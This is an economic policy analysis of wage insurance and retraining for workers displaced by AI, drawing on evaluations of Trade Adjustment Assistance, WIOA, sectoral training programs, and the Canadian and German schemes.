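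Wage insurance could lead a worker to settle for a bad job and be stuck with it when the payments end. But waiting can also lower her pay, because employers tend to offer less to people who have been out of work for longer. Among the workers Hyman and colleagues followed, those who found a job after one quarter without work replaced noticeably more of their old earnings than those who took two quarters. A program that speeds up the search can therefore lower starting pay by encouraging workers to accept worse offers, but also raise it by shortening their time out of work. We need data to tell which effect is larger.

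The main alternative is a bonus for finding work quickly, which pays the same amount whatever the new wage and so gives no extra help to the people who lose most. Several American experiments with such bonuses found much smaller effects on employment, but the bonuses were only about a tenth the size of an average wage insurance payment.

### Comparing workers on either side of 50

Hyman and colleagues studied wage insurance by comparing laid-off workers on either side of its age limit. When the Labor Department certified a layoff, everyone in the group could get training and extra income support, but only those who were 50 or over when they found a new job could get wage insurance. Workers who lost their jobs just after turning 50 should otherwise be much like colleagues who lost theirs just before. Comparing recipients with everybody else would make the program look bad, because people must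 take a pay cut to collect wage insurance.

The study matched TAA petitions from May 2009 onwards with Census Bureau records of quarterly earnings in 24 states and the District of Columbia. The sample included 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms. All the workers had earned steadily before the layoff and then spent at least one full quarter without work. The study excluded people who turned 50 in the year and a half after losing their jobs, since they became eligible for wage insurance partway through that period.

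Federal disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work. To account for this, the researchers repeated the comparison among workers whose petitions the department had denied. Those workers faced the same disability rules but could not get wage insurance.

Two years after layoff, employment among certified workers was 8.8 percentage points higher just above age 50 than just below it. Among denied workers, it was 7.7 points lower. The estimated effect of wage insurance is the difference between these gaps, 16.5 points.

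The effect of wage insurance on employment ranged from 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years and faded to about zero by the end of the fourth. But by then the extra earnings, not counting the wage insurance payments, had added up to $18,260, which is 27 percent of the $68,630 that workers just under 50 earned over the four years.

About two-thirds of that gain came from working more. Eligible workers' first spell without work was one quarter shorter than that of workers just under 50, who went nearly six quarters without a job. The rest came from higher pay among those who had jobs, mostly in the fourth year. Starting pay was no lower, so the feared move into worse jobs did not happen on average. Wage insurance also did not help people move into growing industries, which its supporters had hoped it would. About 63 percent of re-employed workers had changed industry within three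 years, whether or not they were eligible.

### How far to trust the size of the effect

Nearly half of the 16.5 points comes from the drop among denied workers, so the result depends heavily on whether they are a fair comparison. There is good evidence that they are. Disability rules ease again at 55 but wage insurance does not change, and employment among certified workers fell at that age by about as much as among denied workers at 50. Without that comparison, the gain for certified workers alone was about $10,000 over four years, judging by a chart in NBER's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), a summary of the study.

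The small number of people who received money is a bigger puzzle. Hyman and colleagues estimate that about half of eligible workers used any TAA service, and that at most a quarter of the 50-year-olds who did so collected wage insurance. That implies at most about one eligible worker in eight received a payment. Yet eligibility appears to have put between 8 and 17 more workers in every hundred into jobs, about as many as received a payment.

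Part of the explanation is that people can respond to the offer without receiving a payment. A worker who searches harder because of wage insurance may find a job that pays too well to qualify, and 32 percent of re-employed workers under 50 earned more than before or more than the limit. The main sample also covers only the half of certified petitions where the researchers expected high take-up. When they varied this restriction, the estimated earnings gain ranged from about $12,000 to $22,000.

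Even so, the full effect looks large. The researchers measured a reduction of a whole quarter in the first spell without work, but their job-search model, which assumed that 53 percent of workers knew about the program, predicted a reduction of about half a quarter. The two results don't conflict, because the statistical margin on the measurement runs from about 0.3 to 1.7 quarters, but half a quarter is the safer number for a budget.

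### Whether it pays for itself

The study estimates that wage insurance cost about $3,100 per eligible worker, with $2,970 going to payments and $149 to administration. The payment figure is probably too high because it is based on counting everyone who knew about wage insurance as a recipient. The government saved an estimated $10,818 per eligible worker, slightly over half from lower unemployment payments and the rest from taxes on the extra earnings. Savings on training and disability benefits would add to this total.

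If the true effect were half as large, the savings would be about $5,400 and the program would still pay for itself. That is unusual for a benefit. Most studies of unemployment insurance find that recipients gain between 40 cents and a dollar for each dollar of net cost.

The result may not carry over to a program for all displaced workers. The calculation credits the government with $5,031 for each quarter by which a worker's time without a job is shortened. That is reasonable under TAA, where income support could last 130 weeks. Ordinary UI usually ends after 26 weeks, so if a worker finds a job after five quarters instead of six, the state saves nothing on benefits. Without the UI savings, and with half the effect on earnings, the government would recover about $2,500 of its $3,100 cost. This estimate is pessimistic, because much of the improvement came from people who returned to work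 after a single quarter, when they could still have been drawing UI. A general program would probably recover most of its cost, but budgets should not assume a profit.

### Virginia, Canada and Germany

An earlier study of the same program, *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), had less encouraging results. It followed 2,030 displaced workers in Virginia, using state records of who received payments. Among those aged 50 to 54 at the layoff, 30 percent collected wage insurance, compared with 5 percent of those aged 45 to 49, some of whom turned 50 in time to qualify. For about three years, the older group was more likely to have a job. After that, its employment was equal or slightly lower, and its earnings were consistently a little lower.

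The Virginia study's design explains some of the difference. Employment and earnings after a layoff decline steadily with age, so comparing two five-year age bands hides a jump at 50. The study also had no denied workers to show the effect of the disability rules. Its long-run result is still a useful caution because a program manager would see the same pattern in the raw records.

Both studies compare wage insurance with TAA's training, not with ordinary UI. Most of the younger Virginia workers enrolled in courses, and people in training usually aren't working, so some of the early employment gain reflects the time that training takes. In the job search model, cutting income support from ten quarters to the usual two reduced the effect of wage insurance on time without work by at most 6.7 percent, which suggests that the long payments weren't the main cause of the effect. The model doesn't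 include the courses themselves.

Canada tested wage insurance with a randomized trial, the Earnings Supplement Project, in five cities. Howard Bloom and colleagues reported the results in 1999 and 2001. The supplement was more generous than TAA's, covering 75 percent of the gap between workers' old and new wages for two years, but workers had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks. Few collected it, and the effects were modest. In a follow-up survey, the main obstacle was finding suitable full-time work in time.

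Germany's scheme, called Entgeltsicherung, was for displaced workers aged 50 and over. It paid half the gap between old and new pay in the first year and 30 percent in the second. Workers had to apply before starting the new job. Martin Brussig and colleagues, in one of several German evaluations from 2006, found minimal effects. They pointed to the need for prior approval, the difficulty of getting it for jobs outside collective agreements, and job placement agencies' lack of interest in programs for older workers. Gesine Stephan and colleagues later tested whether informing workers about the scheme would help. More people learned about it, but take-up rose only slightly, and the resulting estimates of employment effects were too noisy to be very informative.

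| | TAA after 2009 | Canada | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the gap | 50% for two years | 75% for two years | 50%, then 30% |
| Paid on a fall from $48,000 to $38,000, before any cap | $10,000 | $15,000 | $8,000 |
| Age | 50 and over | No such limit | 50 and over |
| Main hurdle | Certified layoff, pay limit | Full-time job within 26 weeks | Application before starting the job |
| Study method | Comparison around age 50 | Randomized trial | Comparisons of eligible and ineligible workers; information experiment |
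| Effect on employment | 8 to 17 points for two years, fading by year four | Modest | Minimal or unclear |

The most generous formula didn't produce the largest effect, which suggests that the conditions matter more than the percentage. More than 30 percent of eligible American workers who found jobs took longer than 26 weeks to find them, so Canada's deadline would have excluded them. A related Canadian experiment, the Self-Sufficiency Project, gave people a year to find full-time work and paid half the gap between their earnings and a fixed benchmark. Its effects were similar to those in the TAA study, and it also paid for itself.

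The methods differ too. A randomized trial is the more reliable design, but it can't detect much if few participants take up the offer. The American estimate is larger, but it relies on a cleverer and more fragile comparison. Together, the results suggest that wage insurance with easy conditions probably speeds up the return to work, though by a still uncertain amount, and that strict conditions can remove most of the benefit.

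### Why so few Americans used it

Between 2009 and 2021, a little over 30,000 workers received wage insurance through TAA, averaging about $5,600 each. The total, roughly $170 million, was less than 2 percent of the $9.2 billion TAA spent from 2009 to 2022. TAA served 341,311 displaced workers over that period, so about one in eleven collected wage insurance.

The age limit excluded more than half of the study's certified sample, whose average age was 45. In the survey that Hyman and colleagues used, only 53 percent of eligible workers knew the benefit existed. Some who knew about it found a job that paid as well as their old one, retired or chose training. During the pilot, the 26-week deadline and the requirement to choose between wage insurance and training further reduced participation.

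An automatic system could fix some of this. A state could use its wage records to calculate the payment and offer it to the worker, but the offer would come months after she started her new job, too late to affect which job she took. For the benefit to shorten her search, the state has to tell her about it when she first claims UI, preferably with an example based on her own wage.

### Applying it to AI job losses

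The evidence comes from people who lost their jobs at about 50, most of them without a degree, but AI may affect other kinds of workers. The table compares TAA's rules with an illustrative wider scheme that has no age limit, covers new jobs paying up to $100,000 and pays up to $20,000 over two years. The operator's wages are TAA averages, and the other wages are invented.

| Worker | Old and new pay | Total under TAA's rules | Total under the wider scheme |
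|---|---|---|---|
| Machine operator, 51 | $48,400 to $37,500 | $10,000 | $10,900 |
| Call-center agent, 44 | $42,000 to $34,000 | $0 | $8,000 |
| Insurance manager, 52 | $110,000 to $75,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Cafe worker, 30 | $28,000 to $26,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| Accounting graduate, 22 | None to $36,000 | $0 | $0 |

Removing the age limit would help younger workers such as the call-center agent, and there is no particular reason to think that wage insurance works only for people over 50. Younger workers have more years left to benefit from learning a new trade, so they might use the payments to change industry, which the older workers did not do. That is only a guess, because the study can't measure it. People in their early twenties, the group with the clearest decline in hiring, would still get little or nothing. The graduate, for example, has no old wage to insure. A program could give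 her a benchmark wage instead, as the Self-Sufficiency Project did. If it paid half the gap between her $36,000 and a benchmark of $50,000, she would receive $7,000 a year, but the program would then be a subsidy for low-paid new workers in general and would cost far more.

**Higher salaries.** A limit of $50,000 would exclude many office workers whose work AI can do. Raising it would include them but create a political problem, because the manager would collect nearly twice as much as the operator and ten times as much as the cafe worker. She has lost more, but she still earns $75,000. Paying a lower percentage on the part of the old wage above, say, $80,000 would narrow the difference. Reducing payments gradually as the new wage rises would also keep a worker from losing her whole benefit by earning one more dollar.

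**Wages that fall across an occupation.** TAA's formula is based on the assumption that a pay cut affects only the individual worker and that her wage will recover. If AI reduces the value of claims handling everywhere, a claims handler who loses her job and takes a lower-paid one will still be on the lower wage when the payments end after two years. Colleagues who kept their jobs but took a pay cut would receive nothing.

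Employers could also capture part of the subsidy by offering lower wages. If most applicants for a job have wage insurance, an employer that cuts its offer from $38,000 to $36,000 saves $2,000, while each insured applicant loses only $1,000 because the government makes up the other half. Under TAA, employers had no reason to do this, because fewer than 0.3 percent of new UI claimants were eligible and employers didn't know which ones. Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024), the researchers' account for the New York Fed, warns that a larger program might lead employers to lower their offers, which would reduce the gains. A program for a single occupation would be most at risk, because nearly every applicant would have the subsidy. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* opposes wage and training subsidies for particular occupations, with radiologists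 as its example.

Wage insurance pays nothing to people who can't find a job. It can help workers find one sooner, but it doesn't create vacancies. The study offers some reassurance, since it covers layoffs from 2009 to 2013, when jobs were scarce, and found no significant difference between counties with high and low unemployment. But the program was tiny. If half the jobseekers in a town with few openings had wage insurance, some of those who found work faster would be taking jobs that others would have gotten. A large randomized trial of job-search help in France, by Bruno Crépon and colleagues, found that part of the gain came at the expense of other jobseekers, particularly where jobs were scarce.

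### Proposals and what they would cost

Economists have proposed wage insurance for all displaced workers since the 1980s. Robert Litan, who made one of the first proposals with Robert Lawrence, has now adapted the idea to AI. His *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Brookings, October 2026) gives new details and costs for insuring workers against disruption.

Official displacement figures give a rough independent estimate of what a general scheme would cost. Of the roughly 1.1 million long-tenured workers displaced each year, about two-thirds had another job by the January 2026 survey, and about half of those who moved between full-time jobs earned less than before. That gives about 370,000 people a year with a wage gap. Paying each of them TAA's average of $5,600 would cost about $2.1 billion a year, and paying each the $10,000 cap would cost $3.7 billion.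 Including workers with shorter service would raise the range to between $4.7 billion and $8.4 billion. These estimates don't subtract any savings, and they assume that everyone who qualifies collects.

Most recent proposals combine wage insurance with support for people who have no job. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan*, a 2026 memo from a center-left think tank, calls for federal wage insurance for mid- and late-career workers and automatic triggers for UI. The economist Ioana Marinescu goes further in *Resilient by Design* (2025). If AI raises unemployment only briefly, an insurance program would give displaced workers longer UI, retraining and wage insurance. If joblessness becomes large and lasting, an income guarantee would take over, with less emphasis on getting people back to work. This order makes sense because wage insurance works only when there are jobs to take. But her insurance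 program is for workers displaced by AI, so it would need a causal test like TAA's.

### What a trigger should change

Wage insurance doesn't need a trigger to start. A worker who takes a pay cut in a healthy economy has lost just as much as others who left the same employer, and the payments are most likely to help when the job market is good. A trigger could be useful for changing the terms when jobs become scarce.

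The argument for raising the cap in a slump is that layoffs do more damage then. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter estimated in 2011 that men who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of earnings over the following decades if unemployment was below 6 percent, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. But 85 percent of TAA recipients never reached the cap, so raising it would help only those with the largest losses. Congress raised it from 2009 to 2011, but Hyman and colleagues estimate a single effect for the whole period, so their results don't show whether the extra $2,000 mattered. Adjusting the cap for inflation every year would probably do more good than raising it in emergencies.

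The case for extra time is stronger. Suppose the operator takes 15 months to find a job. With 26 weeks of UI, her two years of wage insurance start in month six, so she has 15 months of payments left when she starts work. If a trigger adds 26 weeks of UI, the two years start in month 12, and she has 21 months left. TAA's rule therefore lengthens wage insurance automatically when UI is extended, provided that she claims the extra weeks. A simpler rule would give everyone two full years from the first day of the new job, as long as they found it within, say, three years of the layoff. That would remove the penalty for a long search but weaken the incentive to find work quickly.

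Whatever the trigger changes, it should fix each worker's terms on the date of her layoff. Wage insurance works by making a job offer more attractive, and it can't do that if the worker has to guess next year's unemployment rate to know what she would receive.

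## Choosing and timing retraining

Wage insurance helps people who can find a job with the skills they already have, and retraining is meant for the rest. TAA is the most closely studied attempt to retrain displaced workers, and its two leading evaluations reached very different results. In 2012, the research firms Mathematica and Social Policy Research Associates estimated a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant. In 2018, the economist Benjamin Hyman estimated that workers approved for TAA earned about $50,000 more over ten years than similar workers who were not. These estimates aren't directly comparable, because only the first counts the program's costs and the two studies followed different workers for different lengths of time.

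### Matching participants with other claimants

*The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet, 2012) couldn't use a randomized trial, because every eligible worker had a legal right to TAA. Instead, it compared TAA participants with unemployment insurance claimants who had lost jobs at about the same time in similar areas but weren't eligible for TAA. The participants came from petitions certified in the year from November 2005 in 26 randomly chosen states, 25 of which supplied full data. About half of eligible workers counted as participants because they received a significant benefit, such as training or the Trade Readjustment Allowance. The two groups were matched on age, education, health, past wages, length of service, union status and other characteristics.

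Participants fell well behind the matched claimants at first because many were in class. About 66 percent of participants took some training, compared with 27 percent of the matched claimants, and participants spent about eight times as many weeks in education. In the fourth year, they worked about as many weeks as the matched claimants but earned $3,300 less.

That comparison probably makes TAA look worse than it was, since it includes claimants who found work within weeks and would never have needed a long program. The researchers therefore made a second comparison, using only claimants who had used up their UI. In this comparison, participants worked about three weeks more in the fourth year and earned about the same. But it probably makes TAA look better than it was, because it selects people who had failed to find work. The researchers treat the two results as lower and upper bounds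 on TAA's effect.

Participants lost an average of $26,837 each because the extra income support didn't make up for their lower earnings. The rest of society lost $26,965 per participant, just over half of it in program costs. To break even, participants would have had to earn at least $2,124 a year more than the matched claimants from the fifth year until they retired.

The four-year limit is a serious weakness, because participants spent an average of 80 weeks in the program. About half the trainees finished their courses after the Great Recession had begun, while more of the matched claimants had gone back to work before it. Matching also can't account for differences that no record shows. For example, someone who expects never to find another job like her old one is more likely to sign up for a two-year course.

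The average also combines two groups with different outcomes. Participants who drew income support without a TAA-funded course worked and earned less than the matched claimants throughout the four years. Those who took a course caught up with the claimants in employment by the fourth year, but not in earnings. Even so, the benefits didn't exceed the costs for any age group or type of service.

### Comparing lenient and strict investigators

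*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman 2018) uses chance differences in which Labor Department investigator handled a petition. Supervisors assigned petitions mainly according to how busy each investigator was, and some investigators approved far more than others. Two similar groups of workers from the same industry could therefore have different chances of approval.

For each petition, Hyman calculated the share of the investigator's other cases that ended in approval. He compared workers within narrow industries and adjusted for investigators who specialized. Being assigned an investigator whose approval rate was 10 percentage points higher raised a group's chance of approval by about 6 points. If, for example, workers assigned to the more lenient investigator earned $600 a year more on average, the implied gain for those approved because of the assignment would be $600 ÷ 0.06, or $10,000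 a year, since they make up only 6 in 100 of the workers assigned.

Approved workers differ from denied ones in other ways, which can bias a direct comparison. That comparison suggests that approved workers earned $964 less a year after the training period. Comparing workers by the investigator assigned to their case instead gives a gain of $10,256 a year. It also shows no difference in earnings before the layoffs, as expected if the assignment was close to random.

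Hyman used Census Bureau earnings records for about 300,000 workers in 24 states and the District of Columbia between 1990 and 2011. Approved workers gave up roughly $10,000 in income while training, but after ten years they were about $50,000 ahead in total. About two-thirds of the gain came from working more and the rest from higher pay. By the tenth year, the yearly gain had disappeared in states where TAA training was relatively short, but it lasted in states with longer training.

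Hyman had no records of who enrolled, so the study measures the effect of approval, which brought income support as well as courses. The lasting gains in states with longer training suggest that the courses mattered, but those states may also have had better colleges.

The size of the gain is also hard to believe. If between a quarter and a half of approved workers used the program, and nobody else benefited from approval, a gain of $50,000 per approved worker means $100,000 to $200,000 per user. That is roughly four to seven years of pay for these workers, who earned about $27,000 a year before the layoff. Some workers may have gained in other ways, but a government planning a budget should assume a much smaller gain.

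The result also applies mainly to petitions that could have gone either way and to factory workers who earned less than $50,000 a year, so it provides little evidence about the insurance manager who earns $110,000.

### Why the results differ

| | D'Amico and Schochet | Hyman |
|---|---|---|
| Who is compared | People who used TAA and similar UI claimants who weren't eligible | Workers whose petitions went to more and less lenient investigators |
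| When they lost their jobs | Mostly 2005–06 | About 1990 to 2011 |
| Follow-up | Up to four years | Ten years |
| What the headline figure counts | Lost output and program costs, minus savings | Workers' earnings |
| Main weakness | Participants may differ from claimants in ways no record shows | No data on who trained, and an implausibly large gain per user |

Both studies found that training costs workers a lot of income at first. Their findings differ on what happens next, and the 2012 study covered only four years, so it provides little evidence about years five to ten. If the gains end after ten years, as Hyman found on average, the 2012 participants would have six years to recover their $26,837. They would need to gain about $4,500 a year, or more after discounting. Hyman's estimate is well above that amount, but the 2012 participants were still behind or only level in their fourth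 year.

Hyman's estimate of the return to society after costs is less encouraging than the $50,000 figure. It ranges from zero to 9.1 percent a year, depending on how much economic harm the taxes that fund TAA do.

Hyman better accounts for who chooses to enroll, while the 2012 evaluation measures the costs in more detail. Together, they suggest that longer training can pay off over a decade, and that income support without training does little for later earnings.

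Earlier research was mostly discouraging. Leibenluft describes two studies. A 1981 Mathematica survey of workers who began receiving TAA in 1976 concluded that the program did little to reduce their losses, and a study of late-1980s recipients found that training had no substantial effect on earnings in the first three years. Kara Reynolds and John Palatucci concluded in 2011 that TAA didn't improve employment overall, but that training raised the chance of having a job by 10 to 12 percentage points compared with other TAA recipients. That comparison may overstate the benefit of training, since the other recipients included people waiting to retire.

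### Making income support depend on a course

TAA required workers to train to receive income support, but the rule had limited effect because states could waive it, for example for workers who expected to retire. In the 2012 evaluation, more than 90 percent of participants received income support, but only about half took a TAA-funded course.

Congress abolished that waiver in 2011. By 2021, 51 percent of participants were in training and only 26 percent drew the allowance. The 2021 figures also count people who received only case management, so the two years aren't strictly comparable, but the allowance was clearly no longer the main thing TAA provided.

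States issued so many waivers to protect workers' benefits that the 2002 training deadlines had almost no effect on how soon training began, according to D'Amico and Schochet. Trainees started an average of 32 weeks after their UI claim. Some were waiting for the Labor Department's ruling, others for a place on a course or for the state to approve their plan. Those who started within 13 weeks went on to work and earn more than those who waited a year or longer, although more motivated people may also have enrolled sooner.

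During the Great Recession, Congress extended unemployment insurance (UI) to as many as 99 weeks in states with high unemployment. Some workers then put off training, missed the enrollment deadline and lost all their income support from Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). An automatic trigger that adds weeks of UI could cause the same problem unless the law also changes the training deadline. The simplest fix is to let workers enroll any time while they are drawing UI, and to guarantee support for the full length of the course from the day it begins.

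A deadline can also push people into the wrong course. Of the trainees who had jobs in the fourth year, only 37 percent worked in the field they had trained for. They earned $5,000 to $6,000 more that year than trainees working in other fields. Trainees who had received a career assessment were more likely to find work in their field.

### The argument that these programs idle workers

Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator, and Michael Solon of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, oppose new programs of this kind for AI. In *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, a Wall Street Journal op-ed from February 2026, they argue that society gains from new technology when workers move quickly to new jobs. In their view, past safety nets did little for workers making that move, raised costs for everyone else and could now leave millions idle.

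The TAA evidence partly supports them. Participants who drew income support without taking a TAA-funded course, the group they describe, did worst. D'Amico and Schochet also cite a review that found each extra week of UI lengthens unemployment by 0.1 to 0.5 weeks. At that rate, 26 extra weeks would keep people out of work 3 to 13 weeks longer.

But most participants were working or in training. After the first year, they were as likely as the matched claimants to be doing one or the other. Their earnings fell because they were in class, which is a reasonable investment if the course leads to a better job. Hyman found that in areas with high unemployment, approval made workers about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another local labor market and 28 points more likely to change industry, so the program seems to have encouraged the mobility that Gramm and Solon want. With little help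 after the China shock, many former factory workers neither moved nor found new jobs.

The case against requiring training is stronger than the case against offering it. A worker who enrolls only to keep her allowance takes up a college place and gains little from it. It would be better to pay ordinary and extended unemployment insurance without a training condition, and to reserve any further support for people who choose to take a course.

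### Retraining workers from AI-exposed jobs

The main evidence on AI comes from the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), which funds training for low-income adults and displaced workers, whatever the reason they need it. In the New York Fed paper *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) matched about 108,000 trainees with people who had received only job-search help. The people in each pair had left the program in the same year and worked in the same broad occupation group, with similar exposure to AI.

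Trainees from highly exposed occupations earned about $1,470 a quarter more than the workers they were matched with in the three quarters after the program, a gain of around 14 percent. Those who trained for another AI-intensive occupation gained about $1,040, or 29 percent less. In a later version that adds 2024 data, the gain for exposed workers was about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 in 2022–24. Hyman and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to moves into less exposed work, and to a lesser extent to courses that teach people to work alongside AI.

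Three quarters is a short follow-up, and the estimates leave out the income people gave up while training. If a trainee gave up $10,000, recovering it at $1,470 a quarter would take almost seven quarters. Caseworkers also decide who gets a course and may pick the people most likely to succeed. The exposed trainees had most often been customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks, so the results are more relevant to the call-center agent than to the insurance manager. Karen Ni, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the results come mainly from lower-income displaced workers and don't mean that everyone should retrain.

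*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Google DeepMind, May 2026) is more pessimistic. It examines 23 million WIOA records from 2017 to 2023 and concludes that the program rarely moved people into work less exposed to automation. Many returned to their old field. The paper suggests that participants' wage gains may be partly a natural recovery, since people often seek help when their earnings are unusually low.

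The New York Fed team's matching should remove much of that recovery, because people who sought only job-search help had usually been through a bad period too. The two papers also cover different people. The New York Fed team counted fewer than 1.7 million training spells between 2012 and 2023, so most of the 23 million records must belong to people who never took a course. The papers also measure exposure differently. DeepMind scores how routine a job's tasks are.

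A randomized trial of the programs that came before WIOA gives more reason for caution. Mathematica reported in 2017 that it found no sign that access to training money raised earnings over 30 months beyond what one-to-one help from staff achieved. Many people without the money found courses elsewhere, which makes an effect harder to detect. Still, one-to-one help is cheap, and a trigger could fund more of it before funding more courses.

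### Training for a particular industry

The strongest randomized evidence for training comes from sectoral programs, which prepare people for jobs in one industry with the help of its employers. WorkAdvance, a trial run by the research organization MDRC, tested four providers in New York, Oklahoma and Ohio starting in 2011. The providers screened applicants, taught technical and workplace skills, helped people find jobs and stayed in touch afterwards. Participants earned about 14 percent more than the control group in the second year. The gains were largest at Per Scholas, which trained people in New York for IT support.

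Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed WorkAdvance and similar trials in 2022 and found earnings gains of 12 to 34 percent after training. The gains came mainly from moving people into better-paid industries and occupations, and less from raising employment.

A large automatic program may not match WorkAdvance's results, for two reasons. WorkAdvance providers accepted only about one applicant in five, and a provider that had to take everyone laid off in a bad month would probably do worse. The participants were also low-income jobseekers, whereas a 51-year-old machine operator with seven years at one plant has more pay to replace and fewer years left to use a new skill.

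Year Up, a program for 18- to 24-year-olds, is more relevant to people struggling to get a first job. It combines six months of classes with a six-month internship. In a randomized trial, it raised earnings by roughly $7,000 a year, and the gains lasted several years. It cost about $28,000 per person, and employers paid more than half. Most participants had no degree, so the accounting graduate wouldn't be typical, but an internship would give her the experience that firms have stopped providing through trainee jobs.

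### Before the layoff or after

Retraining before a layoff seems sensible, but few workers used TAA's option to do so, partly because states had no lists of the people whose jobs were at risk. Part-time courses would have fitted around a full-time job, but they didn't qualify for TAA income support.

The notice period is more useful for preparation than for classes. In the 60 days before a layoff, a machine operator could have an assessment, choose a course, get it approved and apply. She could then start within a few weeks of losing her job, rather than after the 32 weeks typical of Trade Adjustment Assistance. The layoff notice should trigger immediate funding for counselors and reserve a training grant for each worker who wants one.

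People give up less by training during a slump, because fewer jobs are available, but the evidence on results is mixed. The New York Fed team notes that a review of more than 200 evaluations of job programs found suggestive evidence of larger effects in weak labor markets, while the team's own results were best when employers were short of staff. When a course ends may explain part of this difference. TAA's 2005–06 group started in a reasonable economy and finished in a terrible one. People who start a one-year course soon after a trigger fires have a better chance of graduating into a recovery, though a long slump could outlast the course.

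The supply of courses also has to grow. After 2008, unemployed people applied to community colleges in record numbers just as state budget cuts were forcing colleges to drop classes. TAA trainees joined long waiting lists, particularly for health courses. Giving every worker a voucher would only have lengthened those lists. An automatic program should pay colleges directly to add classes, on the condition that states don't cut their own funding. Colleges need months to do this, so the payments should start at an early signal, such as a statewide rise in layoff notices.

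Help with training shouldn't depend on a trigger to begin with, because a slow decline may never set one off.

### Choosing courses when AI may change the job

TAA's record shows how quickly a sensible course can lose its value. According to Hyman, trainees between 2001 and 2007 most often aimed to become computer operators, office clerks, transcribing-machine operators, medical assistants and nursing aides. Software has since taken over much of the work in the first three occupations. He suspects that the gains from training faded because the skills went out of date. Per Scholas's successful IT support training carries the same risk, because AI systems now handle many of the questions that help desks used to answer.

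Longer training did better in Hyman's study, but AI could change the target job during a two-year course. Programs can reduce this risk by dividing a long course into parts that each lead to a usable qualification. For example, a worker could qualify as a nursing aide in a few months, start earning, and continue towards a nursing license with support. If licensed nursing looks less promising by then, she will have lost little because she can keep working as an aide.

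TAA generally paid for only one training program per certification. A program for AI job losses should allow a second if hiring in the target occupation collapses, with a limit, such as two courses in five years, to control costs.

Exposure scores can help counselors warn people, but the government shouldn't use them to choose which courses to fund, because they are poor predictors of what employers will do. Graduates' recent results are a better guide. States could use their wage records to publish, for each course, how many of last year's graduates found work and how their pay compared with what they earned before. A course with two poor years in a row would lose its funding unless an employer had promised to hire its graduates. The figures would be about a year old, so states could use them to spot a gradual decline but not a sudden one.

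### Too many trainees for one occupation

When a large employer closes, counselors tend to recommend the same few growing occupations to everyone. Suppose 300 of the 600 workers from the car-parts plant retrain, 100 of them as medical assistants. If local clinics hire 40 a year, 60 of the graduates will have to wait, move or take other work. Some of the 40 hired will take jobs that other local people would have got.

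A trigger that released training money across a whole state could leave dozens of towns with too many people training for the same local jobs. The state could publish, for each occupation in a commuting area, the number of people already in training and the number of jobs employers filled the previous year. Once trainees exceeded, say, three-quarters of yearly hiring, the state would fund more places only if an employer committed to hire. The limit shouldn't be absolute, because local hiring figures are rough and some graduates will be willing to move.

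Apprenticeships and on-the-job training can take only as many workers as employers are willing to train. Few TAA workers used them. Employers that are laying people off don't take on apprentices, so these programs would work best in places where only one industry is shrinking.

Some workers will have to move to use their new skills. In Hyman's study, the earnings gains came largely from workers who moved to another area, although those who move probably differ from those who stay. TAA covered up to 90 percent of reasonable moving expenses, but hardly anyone claimed the allowance. Counselors should mention help with moving expenses while workers are still choosing a course.

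## Keeping the money and legal authority in place

A trigger can release extra weeks of UI, wage insurance or training grants only if the law behind it is still in force and Congress has already provided the money. TAA often lacked one or the other. Congress renewed it for a few years at a time, capped its training budget and made states apply for money for staff every year.

### A program that depended on trade deals

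Congress usually renewed or expanded TAA when a president needed votes on trade. The 1974 law that loosened the eligibility test also created the fast-track process for approving trade agreements. According to Leibenluft, Democrats insisted on a larger TAA in 2002 in return for extending the president's power to negotiate trade agreements. The main exception came in 2009, when the recession and Chinese imports prompted the biggest expansion since the 1970s. The Labor Department certified about 280,000 workers in fiscal year 2010, the most since 1980.

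The 2015 renewal of TAA accompanied another extension of trade authority and set dates on which the program would automatically cut back its help. The program reverted to narrower rules in July 2021 and stopped certifying workers a year later. The U.S. Department of Labor estimates that the 2021 change alone excluded about 23,000 production workers and more than 40,000 others, mostly in services.

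By 2022, renewing trade adjustment assistance could no longer be part of a bargain over trade deals. The president's negotiating authority had expired the previous summer, and both parties had turned against new deals. President Biden asked Congress to renew the assistance program, but Congress didn't act.

Unemployment insurance (UI) has been permanent law since 1935, and Extended Benefits since 1970. Congress would have to pass a bill to cut either one, whereas TAA lapsed because Congress did not renew it. This is a strong reason to attach a trigger to UI rather than to a new program with an expiry date.

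### TAA in 2026

TAA remains closed to new groups of workers, and its backlog of petitions kept growing after the lapse. By March 2025 the U.S. Department of Labor had 1,147 undecided petitions, covering about 192,000 workers. Many would probably have failed even without the lapse, because they name companies such as Google, Salesforce and CVS, and service workers no longer qualified. The number of people using TAA fell from 21,286 in fiscal year 2021 to 6,886 in 2023.

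The Trump administration's budget for fiscal year 2026 proposed ending the program altogether. The Commerce Department, which ran a smaller program that advised firms hurt by imports, is removing that program's regulations from September 2028, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Regulations Removed*. Representative Linda Sánchez's *TAA Modernization Act* (2026), which Congress hasn't passed, would restore the rules of June 2021, repeal the clause that ended the program and let a single worker file a petition.

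Even a renewal can take years to reach local offices. The Labor Department didn't publish regulations for the 1981 changes until the end of 1986. Its rule for the 2015 program took effect in September 2020 (Department of Labor, 2020), nine months before that program began to expire.

### How the training money ran out

TAA's income support came from a federal account that paid every eligible claim, while Congress set a fixed sum each year for training. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* reports that in 1987, when certifications were rising quickly, income support was on course to cost $176 million. Training, job search and relocation shared $26 million, and $18 million of that was gone by March. Job search and relocation allowances, to which workers had a legal right, had first claim on half of the remaining $8 million.

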